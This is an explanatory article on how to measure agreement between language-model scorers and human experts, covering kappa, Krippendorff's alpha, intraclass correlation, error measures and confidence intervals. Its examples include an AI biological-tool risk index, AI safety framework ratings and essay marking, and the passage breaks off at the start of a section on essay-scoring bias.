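# Agreement between language models and human experts in structured scoring, from a few items to many

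## What is structured expert scoring, and where does a language model come in?

In structured expert scoring, experts judge a set of items by answering questions fixed in advance, and record each judgement as a number or a category. Teachers mark essays this way, medical reviewers appraise research papers against checklists, and risk analysts rate technologies by the harm they could do. Because the questions are fixed, two people who score the same essay can see exactly where they differ, which is hard to do when each writes a paragraph of general impressions.

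The method is slow because a qualified person has to read each item closely and answer every question about it. Researchers and policy institutes have therefore begun to give part of the work to large language models, AI systems that read documents and answer questions about them. A common first step is to compare the model's scores with expert scores on a small pilot set of items. It is harder to determine whether the agreement found there holds for hundreds or thousands more.

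### The parts of a scoring exercise

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools has all the usual parts of structured expert scoring. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built it to identify the biological AI software whose potential for misuse most needs attention. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes six steps: define categories of tool, search for tools, shortlist them, survey the landscape, assess each tool, and combine the assessments into a composite score.

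Each tool is an item, the thing that receives a rating. The team found 1,131 tools across eight categories: 890 through a literature search, 196 from expert suggestions and 45 through a targeted search. It cut these to 367 that might be at the frontier of the field, then picked 57 finalists (about 5% of the tools found) to score in depth. It chose the finalists to balance different tasks, software architectures and misuse-relevant capabilities rather than at random, so they differ from the other tools by design.

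A criterion is a question used to score every item. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper about testing whether language models refuse dangerous biological requests, groups what the Index assesses under capabilities, misuse potential, accessibility and technological maturity. The scale is the set of possible answers to a criterion, such as yes or no, low to high, or 0 to 100. A total score, called a composite score in the Index, combines the answers about one item into one result, and a cut-off is the score at which an item moves from one class to the next.

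The Index has three classes, separated by two cut-offs. Thirteen of the 57 finalists were red, the class for which the Index recommends action. Another 15 were amber, for which RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* calls for case-by-case follow-up assessment. The other 29 required no immediate action.

People further from the scoring tend to see only the classes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Those shares match 13 of 57 tools and 8 of those 13. With so few tools, moving one from red to amber would lower the 23% to 21%.

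The Index does not name its 57 finalist tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate precaution against misuse, which is probably wise. But it prevents outsiders from giving the same tools to a second panel, or to a language model, and comparing the results. The Index illustrates well how such scoring works, but evidence about agreement has to come from fields that can share their items.

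### What 780 scores cost

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) shows more of the work involved in scoring, because the researchers published their reasoning for every score. They rated documents in which twelve AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their systems. They scored each developer on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores.

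The scale has seven points: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. The steps are smaller at both ends, on the reasoning that distinguishing a missing commitment from a barely mentioned one takes more precision than distinguishing two middling ones. Each criterion has a checklist. One checklist includes whether the framework clearly states the maximum risk the company will accept in each risk domain, and it allows a qualitative answer, such as a scenario.

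The total is a weighted average:

T = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆₅s₆₅

Here s is the framework's score on a criterion, w is that criterion's weight, and the weights add up to one. A few criteria instead use the higher score from two routes to the same objective. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these, for a total of 34%, the highest of the twelve. Cohere had the lowest total, 8%.

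This study ranks the companies without setting a cut-off, and the ranking depends heavily on the choice of criteria. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that looks at more than the published frameworks, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit written commitments. Two careful panels can disagree because they asked different questions, so comparing a model with an expert is informative only if both answered the same questions.

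Human researchers assigned all 780 scores. One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. The team went through more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of rationale and suggested improvements, or roughly 130 words per score. The researchers acknowledge that even with the checklists, the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp.

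That is a sensible way to reach scores one can defend in public, but it produces only one final score for each criterion, and a study of agreement should have at least two independent ones. Running a model on the same documents would show how close it came to the team's final scores, but not whether it differed from the researchers more than they had differed from each other. The level of agreement among the researchers themselves is called the human-human baseline.

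Scores also need revising when the documents change. When a company updated its framework during the assessment, the team re-scored the affected criteria and rechecked the other companies' scores for consistency. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026, after the assessment ended, so its score of 34% applies to an older version.

### When the set outgrows the experts

The number of biological AI tools is growing much faster than the number of safety frameworks. Zakaria reports rapid growth in all eight categories and notes that most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. Manlangit and colleagues used a dataset from the research group Epoch AI that listed 361 models for protein engineering, just one of the eight categories, and found that it still lacked some influential tools. Scoring the 1,131 tools that the Index team found would take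 73,515 scores if each were rated on 65 criteria, as in the framework study.

RAND's response is the Risk Index Observatory, a platform meant to keep the assessments continuously up to date. RAND's *terrorism risk management* page lists the project under 1 June 2026. RAND describes existing assessments as "mostly static and descriptive" and plans to automate the early stages of the work. Web searches will eventually look for new tools in near-real time. A language model specialised in the field will then read the tools' technical descriptions, do a preliminary risk screening and help decide which tools experts should review first. The results will feed summaries on a public website and more detailed dashboards for trusted government users. RAND also plans a calculator for developers to estimate the risk of their own tools, but stresses that a result will not amount to a safety certificate.

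The model in this design works from what people have written about a tool, so a thin or flattering description could mislead the model. An assessor (a human expert who scores items) might instead examine the tool itself.

### Who assigns the score

In manual scoring, an assessor reads the item and assigns every score, as in the framework study. In LLM-assisted scoring, a language model proposes a score and an assessor sees, checks or edits it. In model-only scoring, the model's score is used without review.

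RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* uses model-only scoring. An automated grader marked the responses of 11 language models on a biology benchmark, using rubrics written by the researchers, and it performed on par with human experts in preliminary checks. In most studies that test agreement, the model also scores alone, but researchers use its scores only for comparison. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), for instance, language models received 24 cancer research papers one at a time, each with the full template of questions, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of human experts.

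In LLM-assisted scoring, an assessor who sees the model's proposed score first may accept it out of trust or haste, which makes the two scores match more often than if the assessor had scored without seeing it. High agreement in this arrangement is therefore weak evidence that the model could work alone.

The Observatory will probably mix the arrangements. When the model ranks a tool as worrying, an expert reviews it. This is LLM-assisted scoring if the expert sees the model's rating. A tool with a low ranking may wait a long time for review, and if no expert gets to it, the model's score is in effect the final score. RAND's plan does not specify how many low-ranked tools the experts will check. Ranking a dangerous tool too low is more serious than ranking a harmless one too high, because the dangerous tool may get no expert attention, while the harmless one only wastes some expert time.

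### Three meanings of "more items"

Suppose a study finds that a model agreed closely with experts over 780 scores. These could come from 780 tools with one question each, 12 documents with 65 questions each, or 260 essays that the model marked three times each. People describe all of these as testing on "more items", but they affect agreement in different ways.

The Observatory is meant to rate more tools. Adding tools similar to those already rated leaves the typical level of agreement about the same and lets researchers measure it more precisely. But that level can change if the new tools are of a different kind. The Index gives some reason to expect such a change, since its team chose the 57 finalists for their frontier capabilities, and the other 1,074 tools presumably include many more that are plainly low-risk.

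*BIABench* (2026), which tests AI agents on the analysis of biological images, uses "items" to mean criteria, and its 1,273 items are lines of a rubric. A human expert gave a yes or no on 1,085 of them and skipped the other 188. Agreement between the expert and the model that served as judge varied from one part of the rubric to another, so adding criteria can raise or lower overall agreement by changing the mix of questions. Scores on extra criteria also add less information than the same number of independent scores would, because a vaguely worded document is likely to lose marks on many criteria at once. The 780 framework scores, for example, concern only 12 documents.

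The effect of extra criteria on total scores depends on the kind of error the model makes. If its score on each criterion typically differs from the assessor's by 10 points, sometimes above and sometimes below, and the errors are independent, most of them cancel. Over 65 equally weighted criteria, the total is then typically off by about 10/√65, or 1.2 points. But if a model scores every criterion 5 points too high, its total is also 5 points too high, however many criteria there are. This kind of consistent error is called systematic bias.

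Collecting more ratings of each item reduces the effect of chance variation but does little to reduce bias. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), a language model scored every message in a set of group discussions in three separate runs. The researchers combined the runs by majority vote on whether a message was relevant and by a rounded average on its quality. The runs agreed very closely, which shows that the model was consistent but not that its scores were right, because a model that applies a criterion too generously will tend to do so in every run. The researchers also had a second model score all the messages under the same instructions. This is a stronger check, though two models can make the same mistake in applying a criterion.

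Extra human ratings show how much the experts themselves vary, which repeated runs cannot do. They are also the most expensive kind, so studies usually have few of them. The cancer-paper study had three expert answers to each question, or four answers when a model's was included. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* reports that, with so few answers, a single differing one had a large effect on the agreement statistic and the broader pattern in the data did not show.

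## How is agreement between a model and human assessors measured?

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the number of matching scores divided by the number of items. Suppose an assessor and a model each sort the same 100 software tools into red and not red. Both call 6 tools red, the assessor alone calls another 4 red, the model alone calls a different 4 red, and both call the remaining 86 not red. Percent agreement is then (6 + 86)/100, or 92%.

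Percent agreement is easy to understand and common in published work. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models as graders in medicine, found 13 studies that reported it against expert judgements, with rates from 66% to 96% and a median of 83%. But percent agreement also counts tools that neither rater called red, and these make up 86 of the 92 matches in the example. A model that never called a tool red would miss every tool the assessor called red and still match the assessor on the other 90.

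Percent agreement also tends to fall as a scale gains categories, because raters have more ways to differ. Comparing the rate on a yes-or-no criterion with the rate on a seven-point scale therefore makes little sense. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, judge percent agreement "flawed in nearly all important respects".

### Agreement beyond chance

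The statistician Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to allow for matches that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of matches. Pₑ is the share expected if each rater kept their usual mix of categories but assigned them at random. In the example, each rater rates 10% of tools red. By chance, both would rate a tool red 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and not red 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so Pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The model that never rates a tool red would get 0.

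In another set of 100 tools, where red tools are common, both raters might call the same 46 tools red, each might call 4 red that the other does not, and neither might call the remaining 46 red. Agreement is again 92%, but Pₑ is only 0.50 and kappa is 0.84.

The difference comes from the base rate, the share of items that belong to the category. Kappa is one minus the ratio of actual disagreements to those expected by chance. When each rater calls 10 of 100 tools red, chance would produce 18 disagreements, and the eight actual ones are 44% of that. When each rater calls 50 red, chance would produce 50 disagreements, and eight is only 16% of that. The table keeps the eight disagreements fixed and varies only how many tools each rater calls red.

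| Red tools per rater | Both red | Each alone | Neither | Agreement | Kappa | Assessor's red tools that the model also calls red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 4 | 46 | 92% | 0.84 | 92% |
| 23 | 19 | 4 | 73 | 92% | 0.77 | 83% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 86 | 92% | 0.56 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 91 | 92% | 0.16 | 20% |

The second row has about the same share of red as the 57 finalists in the Global Risk Index. The effect is mild when the categories are split almost evenly. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* describes a case with 90% agreement, where kappa falls only from 0.80 to 0.76 as the ratio of shared positives to shared negatives rises to 2.6 to 1. Kappa drops steeply when one category is rare. For example, McHugh's guide to kappa for clinical researchers cites a comparison of human and automated checks of laboratory samples in which agreement was 94.2% but kappa was 0.555.

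Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the last column of the table suggests that the lower kappa is often warranted. The model missed four of the ten tools the assessor rated dangerous, which matters to anyone searching for such tools but can't be seen from the 92% agreement.

In other cases a low kappa is much less informative. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests the extraction of legal reasoning from court decisions, two annotators rated summaries on a five-point scale and gave almost everything a 4 or a 5. On one criterion they matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. Fourteen summaries would be enough to produce these figures: 11 that both annotators gave a 5, two that only the first gave a 4, and one that only the second gave a 4. The disagreements were minor, and kappa was low because the scores varied so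 little. On another criterion both annotators gave every item a 5, which left kappa undefined because its formula then divides zero by zero.

Kappas are also hard to compare between sets with different base rates. Suppose a model flags 92% of the tools an assessor calls red and clears 92% of the rest. Its kappa is 0.84 if half the tools are red and 0.65 if a tenth are, even though the model's accuracy on each kind of tool is the same.

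Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed an alternative coefficient, AC1, to avoid the paradox. AC1 assumes that chance produces few matches when one category dominates, and it gives 0.90 for the set with ten red tools per rater. But it also gives 0.89 to the model that never rates a tool red, so it is a poor choice when the rare category is the one that matters.

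McHugh recommends reporting both percent agreement and kappa, and thinks percent agreement may be enough when trained raters do little guessing. That advice is risky for rare categories, since a model that never flags a tool can reach 90% agreement without guessing. A better supplement is agreement calculated separately for each category, which *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) credits to Cicchetti and Feinstein. For red, this is twice the number of shared reds divided by all the reds the two raters gave, or 12/20 (60%). For not red, it is 172/180 (96%). Publishing the four counts takes one line and lets readers calculate any measure they like.

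### Near misses and missing scores

Ordinary kappa treats red against amber as no better than red against green. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and the most common version weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ_w = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of items that one rater put in category i and the other in category j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. A disagreement of one category counts as 1, two categories as 4, and three categories as 9.

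Weighting disagreements by size can change kappa substantially. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, print a table of the diagnoses that two neurologists gave to 149 patients in Winnipeg, on a four-step scale from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists agreed on only 64 patients (43%), and the unweighted kappa calculated from the table is 0.21. But 64 of the 85 disagreements were by a single step, so the quadratic weighted kappa is 0.52.

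Both values are correct, and which is more useful depends on how much a one-step difference matters. Squared weights count every one-step difference equally, which is wrong if one of those steps decides whether a patient gets treatment. Weighted kappa also doesn't show which rater was stricter. One neurologist called 84 of these patients certain cases and the other called only 44, a difference that appears in the category totals but not in the coefficient. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) sensibly uses weighted kappa only for the score whose categories have an order.

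Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have both scored every item. Expert panels are rarely so tidy, and Krippendorff's alpha is a more general measure that allows any number of raters and gaps in the data:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores given to the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers judge ten items as 0 or 1 and match on six, so Dₒ is 0.40. Their 20 scores include 14 zeros and 6 ones, so Dₑ, the chance that two scores drawn at random differ, is 2 × 14 × 6/(20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ = 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095, so the observers' 60% agreement was barely better than chance.

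Alpha also depends on how researchers choose to measure the distance between two scores, so an alpha reported without its distance function is hard to interpret. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers score 12 items. Alpha is 0.743 if the scores are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate 40 newspaper articles from 0 to 3 on how competitive a political challenger seemed. Alpha was 0.48 when the ratings were treated as unordered categories and 0.76 when they were treated as ranks.

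Kappa, unlike alpha, is also higher when disagreements are one-sided. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 tools: both call 10 red, and neither calls the other 70 red. If the 20 disagreements split evenly, kappa is 0.375. If only the model calls those 20 red, kappa rises to 0.41. Alpha is 0.38 in both cases. Xie (2013), reviewing the controversy over kappa, lists this behavior of kappa as the second of two paradoxes that Feinstein and Cicchetti made well known.

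The gap is small here, and alpha also depends on the base rate, giving the same 0.56 and 0.84 as kappa for the two sets of red tools. Alpha's main advantage is flexibility. *Rating Roulette* (2025), for example, uses it to compare a model with people and to compare repeated runs of one model.

### A model that is always one point too harsh

Many criteria are scored with numbers, such as essay marks from 1 to 6. A model might mark each of five essays one point below the assessor.

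| Essay | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Model | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The two never give the same mark, but their correlation is perfect. The usual correlation coefficient, Pearson's r, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Each rater's average drops out of this formula, so a constant difference between raters has no effect. Rank correlation discards even more information, keeping only the order of the scores. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of scores. Kendall's tau, if there are no ties, is the share of item pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

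*Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) describes rank correlation as the most widely used measure for model raters. Rank correlation suits a model that only has to decide which tools experts should review first, as in RAND's planned Observatory, but it does not reliably show whether the model will put tools on the right side of a cut-off. A textbook chapter, *Reliability and measurement error*, says that correlation coefficients are useless for assessing systematic error. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first screen and then calculates kappa for the models that pass.

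The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can count the harshness. It splits the variation in scores into three parts: real differences between items (V_items), differences in how generous the raters are (V_raters), and leftover error (V_error). There are two main definitions:

Consistency ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_error)

Absolute-agreement ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_error)

For the five essays, V_items is 0.3, V_raters is 0.5 and V_error is zero, so the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.3/0.8, or 0.38. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency ICC clearly above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of systematic bias.

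The ICC depends on the items as well as the raters. If the assessor had given the essays 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and the model had again marked each a point lower, the absolute-agreement ICC would be 0.83. The model would be just as harsh, but the essays would differ more, so the one-point offset would be a smaller part of the total variation. Koo and Li (2016) warn in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* that a low ICC can come from items that are too alike, and suggest at least 30 varied items and three raters.

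Koo and Li count ten forms of ICC. Besides the definition, the choice that most affects the value is whether it describes one rater or the average of several. Averaging the scores of k raters divides both V_raters and V_error by k, which raises the ICC. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), groups of three people rated each interpretation of an interview excerpt. A single person's ratings had an ICC of 0.49 to 0.55, depending on the criterion, which implies about 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three. The higher figures apply to a study that uses the averages as its standard, but would overstate reliability in a project where one person scores each item.

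Mean absolute error (MAE) is easier to explain to people outside statistics. It is the average size of the difference between the model's score m and the assessor's score h, ignoring its direction:

MAE = (1/n) Σ|mᵢ − hᵢ|

The harsh model has an MAE of one point on both sets of essays. But a model that gave every essay in the table a 4 would have an MAE of only 0.4, even though its scores would not distinguish better essays from worse ones. MAE also doesn't show whether a model's scores are too low, too high or erratic.

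Limits of agreement restore the direction. Bland and Altman (1992), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, describe the method as based on the mean and standard deviation of the differences between two sets of measurements. They had introduced it in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (1986), where they called the use of correlation for this purpose misleading. If d̄ is the average of model score minus assessor score and s is the standard deviation of those differences, the limits are:

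d̄ ± 1.96s

About 95% of differences fall between the limits of agreement if the differences follow a bell curve. Suppose a model scores safety policies an average of 4 points below the assessor on a scale of 0 to 100, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10. The limits are roughly −24 and +16, so the model could easily give a policy that the assessor scored 50 anything from 26 to 66. The same data could have a correlation of 0.9, which would make the agreement look much closer.

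Limits of agreement also have weaknesses. A model that scores weak policies higher than human assessors do, and strong ones lower, may have an average difference near zero, so analysts also plot each difference against the average of the two scores. The limits are also of little use for a criterion with only two or three categories.

No single measure covers every aspect of agreement. *BenGER* (2026), which tests models on German legal reasoning, reports correlations for how systems are ranked, mean absolute error (MAE) for the size of the errors, and kappa for the pass-or-fail decision. It uses all three because each can reveal a failure the others miss. Most scoring projects would benefit from doing the same.

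### Does the range of the scale matter?

Changing a rating scale's range can change agreement even when the items and raters stay the same. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, whose tasks include judging the similarity of sentences, the toxicity of statements and the quality of summaries. Raters could use fractions, so they could express the same view as 3.7 out of 5, 7.4 out of 10 or 74 out of 100.

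For each item, the researchers averaged the students' scores and, separately, the models' scores, then calculated the absolute-agreement ICC between the two sets of averages. The last column below is the plain average of the benchmarks' ICCs.

| Scale | ICC, all items together | MAE as a share of the range | Average ICC of the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.72 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.67 |
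| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.69 |

Agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, but its lead over 0 to 100 was small and did not hold for every task. The 0 to 10 scale did best on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions, and 0 to 100 did best on sentence similarity. With 25 items per benchmark, such differences could easily be noise. The raters were students rather than specialists in what they rated. The experiment gives good reason to keep the same scale from the pilot set to the full set, but only weak support for converting an established expert scale to 0 to 5.

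The ICC for all items together is higher than the average for the separate benchmarks because pooling very different tasks makes the items more varied, which raises the ICC, as it did with the essays. The headline figures are also for an average of six models. On the 0 to 5 scale, single models ranged from 0.60 for Mistral to 0.82 for GPT-4o.

A model can have a similar MAE on two benchmarks but a very different ICC. On the same scale, the MAE was about 10% of the range for both summaries and sentence similarity, but the ICC was 0.58 for summaries and 0.91 for sentence similarity.

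### When models agree with one another

Checking whether several models agree is much cheaper than hiring experts, but their agreement can be very misleading as evidence of accuracy, as a study of medical students shows.

*How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts in which 21 German medical students questioned four fictional patients. Two human raters with medical expertise scored the students from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini did the same, each at a low and a high temperature (a setting for how random a model's output is) and with either a plain prompt or one that told the model to act as a medical expert. Each of these eight model configurations rated every student twice.

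| Raters compared | ICC |
|---|---|
| Small-model configurations with one another | 0.60 to 0.81 |
| Small-model configurations with humans | below 0.20 |
| Large-model configurations with one another | 0.77 to 0.91 |
| Large-model configurations with humans | 0.41 to 0.57 |
| The two humans with each other | 0.45 |

The four small configurations alone showed respectable agreement and no sign of a problem. Repeating the runs would not have revealed the problem, because nearly all the configurations reproduced their own scores well, with ICCs of about 0.76 to 0.87.

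Only a comparison with an expert's scores can reveal a mistake that the models share. The models seem to have shared one on the criterion about whether a student's questions suggested specific causes for the symptoms. They agreed closely with one another but poorly with the humans, and Jung and colleagues suspect that the models and humans understood "suggesting specific causes" differently.

The models also gave higher scores than the humans. The humans' average score was 3.19, the large model's was about 3.3 to 3.4, and the small model's was 3.5 to almost 3.9. Prompting the small model to act as an expert raised its scores, moving them further from the real experts' scores. An absolute-agreement ICC is lower when one rater scores consistently higher than another, so the small model's poor agreement may be partly due to its high scores rather than to ranking the students in the wrong order.

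This is a small study with only two human raters, and both models are old, so the exact figures will not carry over to other projects. But it still shows that models can agree closely with each other and hardly at all with people.

Li and colleagues found a milder version of this with models from six developers. On questions about common misconceptions, rated from 0 to 5, the ICC was 0.88 within the students' panel and 0.82 within the models' panel, but only 0.57 between the two panels.

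Models can also disagree with one another. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.118 between three models given identical prompts for annotating medical advice. Such disagreement is a useful warning because the models cannot all be right, but even when models agree, their scores need to be checked against those of experts before they can be trusted.

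### How much agreement is "substantial"?

Researchers often describe a coefficient with a word. For kappa, the usual words come from Landis and Koch, who labelled values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". They introduced the labels to discuss the neurologists' diagnoses consistently and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary", but later users have mostly applied the labels without repeating that warning.

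Other authors set different thresholds. McHugh considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate for health research, which would rule out the 0.56 from the first example even though the earlier scale rates it as moderate. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* uses 0.60 as its standard for strong agreement but notes that many texts recommend 0.80. For the ICC, Koo and Li suggest calling values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent, but they stress that there are "no standard values for acceptable reliability".

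Even if everyone used the same labels for levels of agreement, the base rate would still affect which label applies. Eight disagreements in 100 tools count as moderate agreement when a tenth of the tools are red and as almost perfect when half are. Changing the weights can also change the label, as it does for the neurologists, whose agreement goes from fair to moderate.

A single label for overall agreement can also hide large differences between criteria, which makes it of little use to a clinic that cares mainly about one of them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested whether models could judge chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, on seven criteria such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Overall agreement with the human consensus was "substantial" for Gemini (kappa 0.75) and Qwen (0.68),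 and moderate for Kimi (0.56). On individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 for Kimi to 1.00 for Gemini.

Hayes and Krippendorff argue that testing whether agreement beats chance is also irrelevant, because data can be better than random and still far too unreliable to use. They prefer to set a minimum and then estimate the probability that the true value falls below it. The result depends heavily on the minimum chosen. For their newspaper ratings, which had an alpha of 0.76, the probability was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

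That choice depends on what the scores are for, which errors do the most harm, and how well experts agree with each other on the same items. A kappa of 0.60 would be disappointing on the questions in *Judge's Verdict*, where people averaged 0.80 with one another, but might be close to the best possible on a criterion that experts themselves disagree about. For finding dangerous tools, the most useful figure from the first example is that the model missed four of the ten tools the assessor called red.

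## What does a larger set of scores show that a handful cannot?

A model that matches an assessor on nine of ten software tools has the same 90% agreement rate as one that matches on 900 of 1,000. The second result is much stronger evidence of how often the model agrees with the assessor, as long as the model, instructions and criteria stay the same and the items are similar. One more mismatch would lower the first rate to 80% but the second only to 89.9%.

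### How precise is 90% agreement?

Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If researchers drew many sets of items and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate of agreement. For percentages, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed agreement, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

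| Items | Matches | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60 to 98% | 39 points |
| 100 | 90 | 83 to 94% | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88 to 92% | 4 points |

The interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes about four times as many items. Going from 10 items to 100 narrows the interval by 27 points, while the next 900 items narrow it by only 8. A pilot set of ten is too small to distinguish a model that matches experts two times in three from one that almost always does, but a hundred items are enough. The other 900 are worth scoring only if the difference between, say, 85% and 92% agreement would change what the project does.

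Many evaluations of language models use a simpler interval, p ± 1.96√[p(1 − p)/n]. For nine matches in ten, it runs from 71% to an impossible 109%. For ten in ten, it shrinks to exactly 100%, which wrongly implies that ten matches prove the model would never differ from the assessor. The Wilson interval for ten in ten is 72% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated sets of 3 to 100 yes-or-no questions with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, both of which worked well on small sets.

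The precision of an estimate can depend on only a small part of the set. In the earlier example of 100 tools, the model also flagged six of the ten tools that the assessor called red. The interval for that 60% is 31% to 83%, because it depends only on the ten red tools. With 1,000 tools, 100 of them red and 60 of those flagged, the interval would be 50% to 69%. Anyone who wants to measure agreement on a rare class should therefore plan the sample around the number of rare items they expect to find.

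### Ten criteria on one item are not ten items

All of these intervals assume that the scores are independent, which is rarely true when assessors score the same item on many criteria. If the model and the assessor interpret a vague passage differently, their scores will differ on every criterion that depends on it.

Bowyer and colleagues give a standard error for this situation, using the example of several questions about one passage of text. It starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of scores that belong to the same passage. If every item has m criteria, and any two results on the same item have a correlation of ρ, the sum simplifies to the ordinary variance multiplied by the design effect:

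Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Scoring 57 items, the number of finalists in the Global Risk Index, on 10 criteria each gives 570 scores. If the within-item correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the 570 scores carry about as much information as 570/3.7, or 154, independent ones. At 90% agreement, accounting for this correlation widens the 95% confidence interval from 87–92% to 84–94%.

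Adding more criteria soon adds little. With a correlation of 0.3, 57 items can never provide the equivalent of more than 57/0.3, or 190, independent scores, however many criteria are used. If the project doubled its scores to 1,140 by scoring the same 57 items on 20 criteria, it would have the equivalent of 170 independent scores. Scoring 114 items on the original 10 criteria would give it 308. New items take more work per score, since somebody has to read them, but they are usually the better use of effort for measuring agreement. At the same correlation, the 780 scores for the 12 AI safety frameworks would be equivalent to only about 39 independent scores.

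The 0.3 is only an illustration, and a real project can estimate the correlation from its pilot set. Repeated runs of a model on the same item create the same problem, often more severely, because the runs tend to be very similar. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, cites Miller's (2024) finding that standard errors that allow for such repeats can be more than three times the usual ones, which corresponds to a design effect above nine. The correction is unreliable when there are few items. In small simulated sets, Bowyer and colleagues found that even the adjusted intervals contained the true rate less often than they should.

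### How many essays does it take to reveal a bias?

A larger set of scores can also distinguish a consistent tendency from chance. If a model marks three essays lower than the teacher did, it may be harsher in general, or the three essays may be unusual. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, calculated how many essays are needed to tell which is the case.

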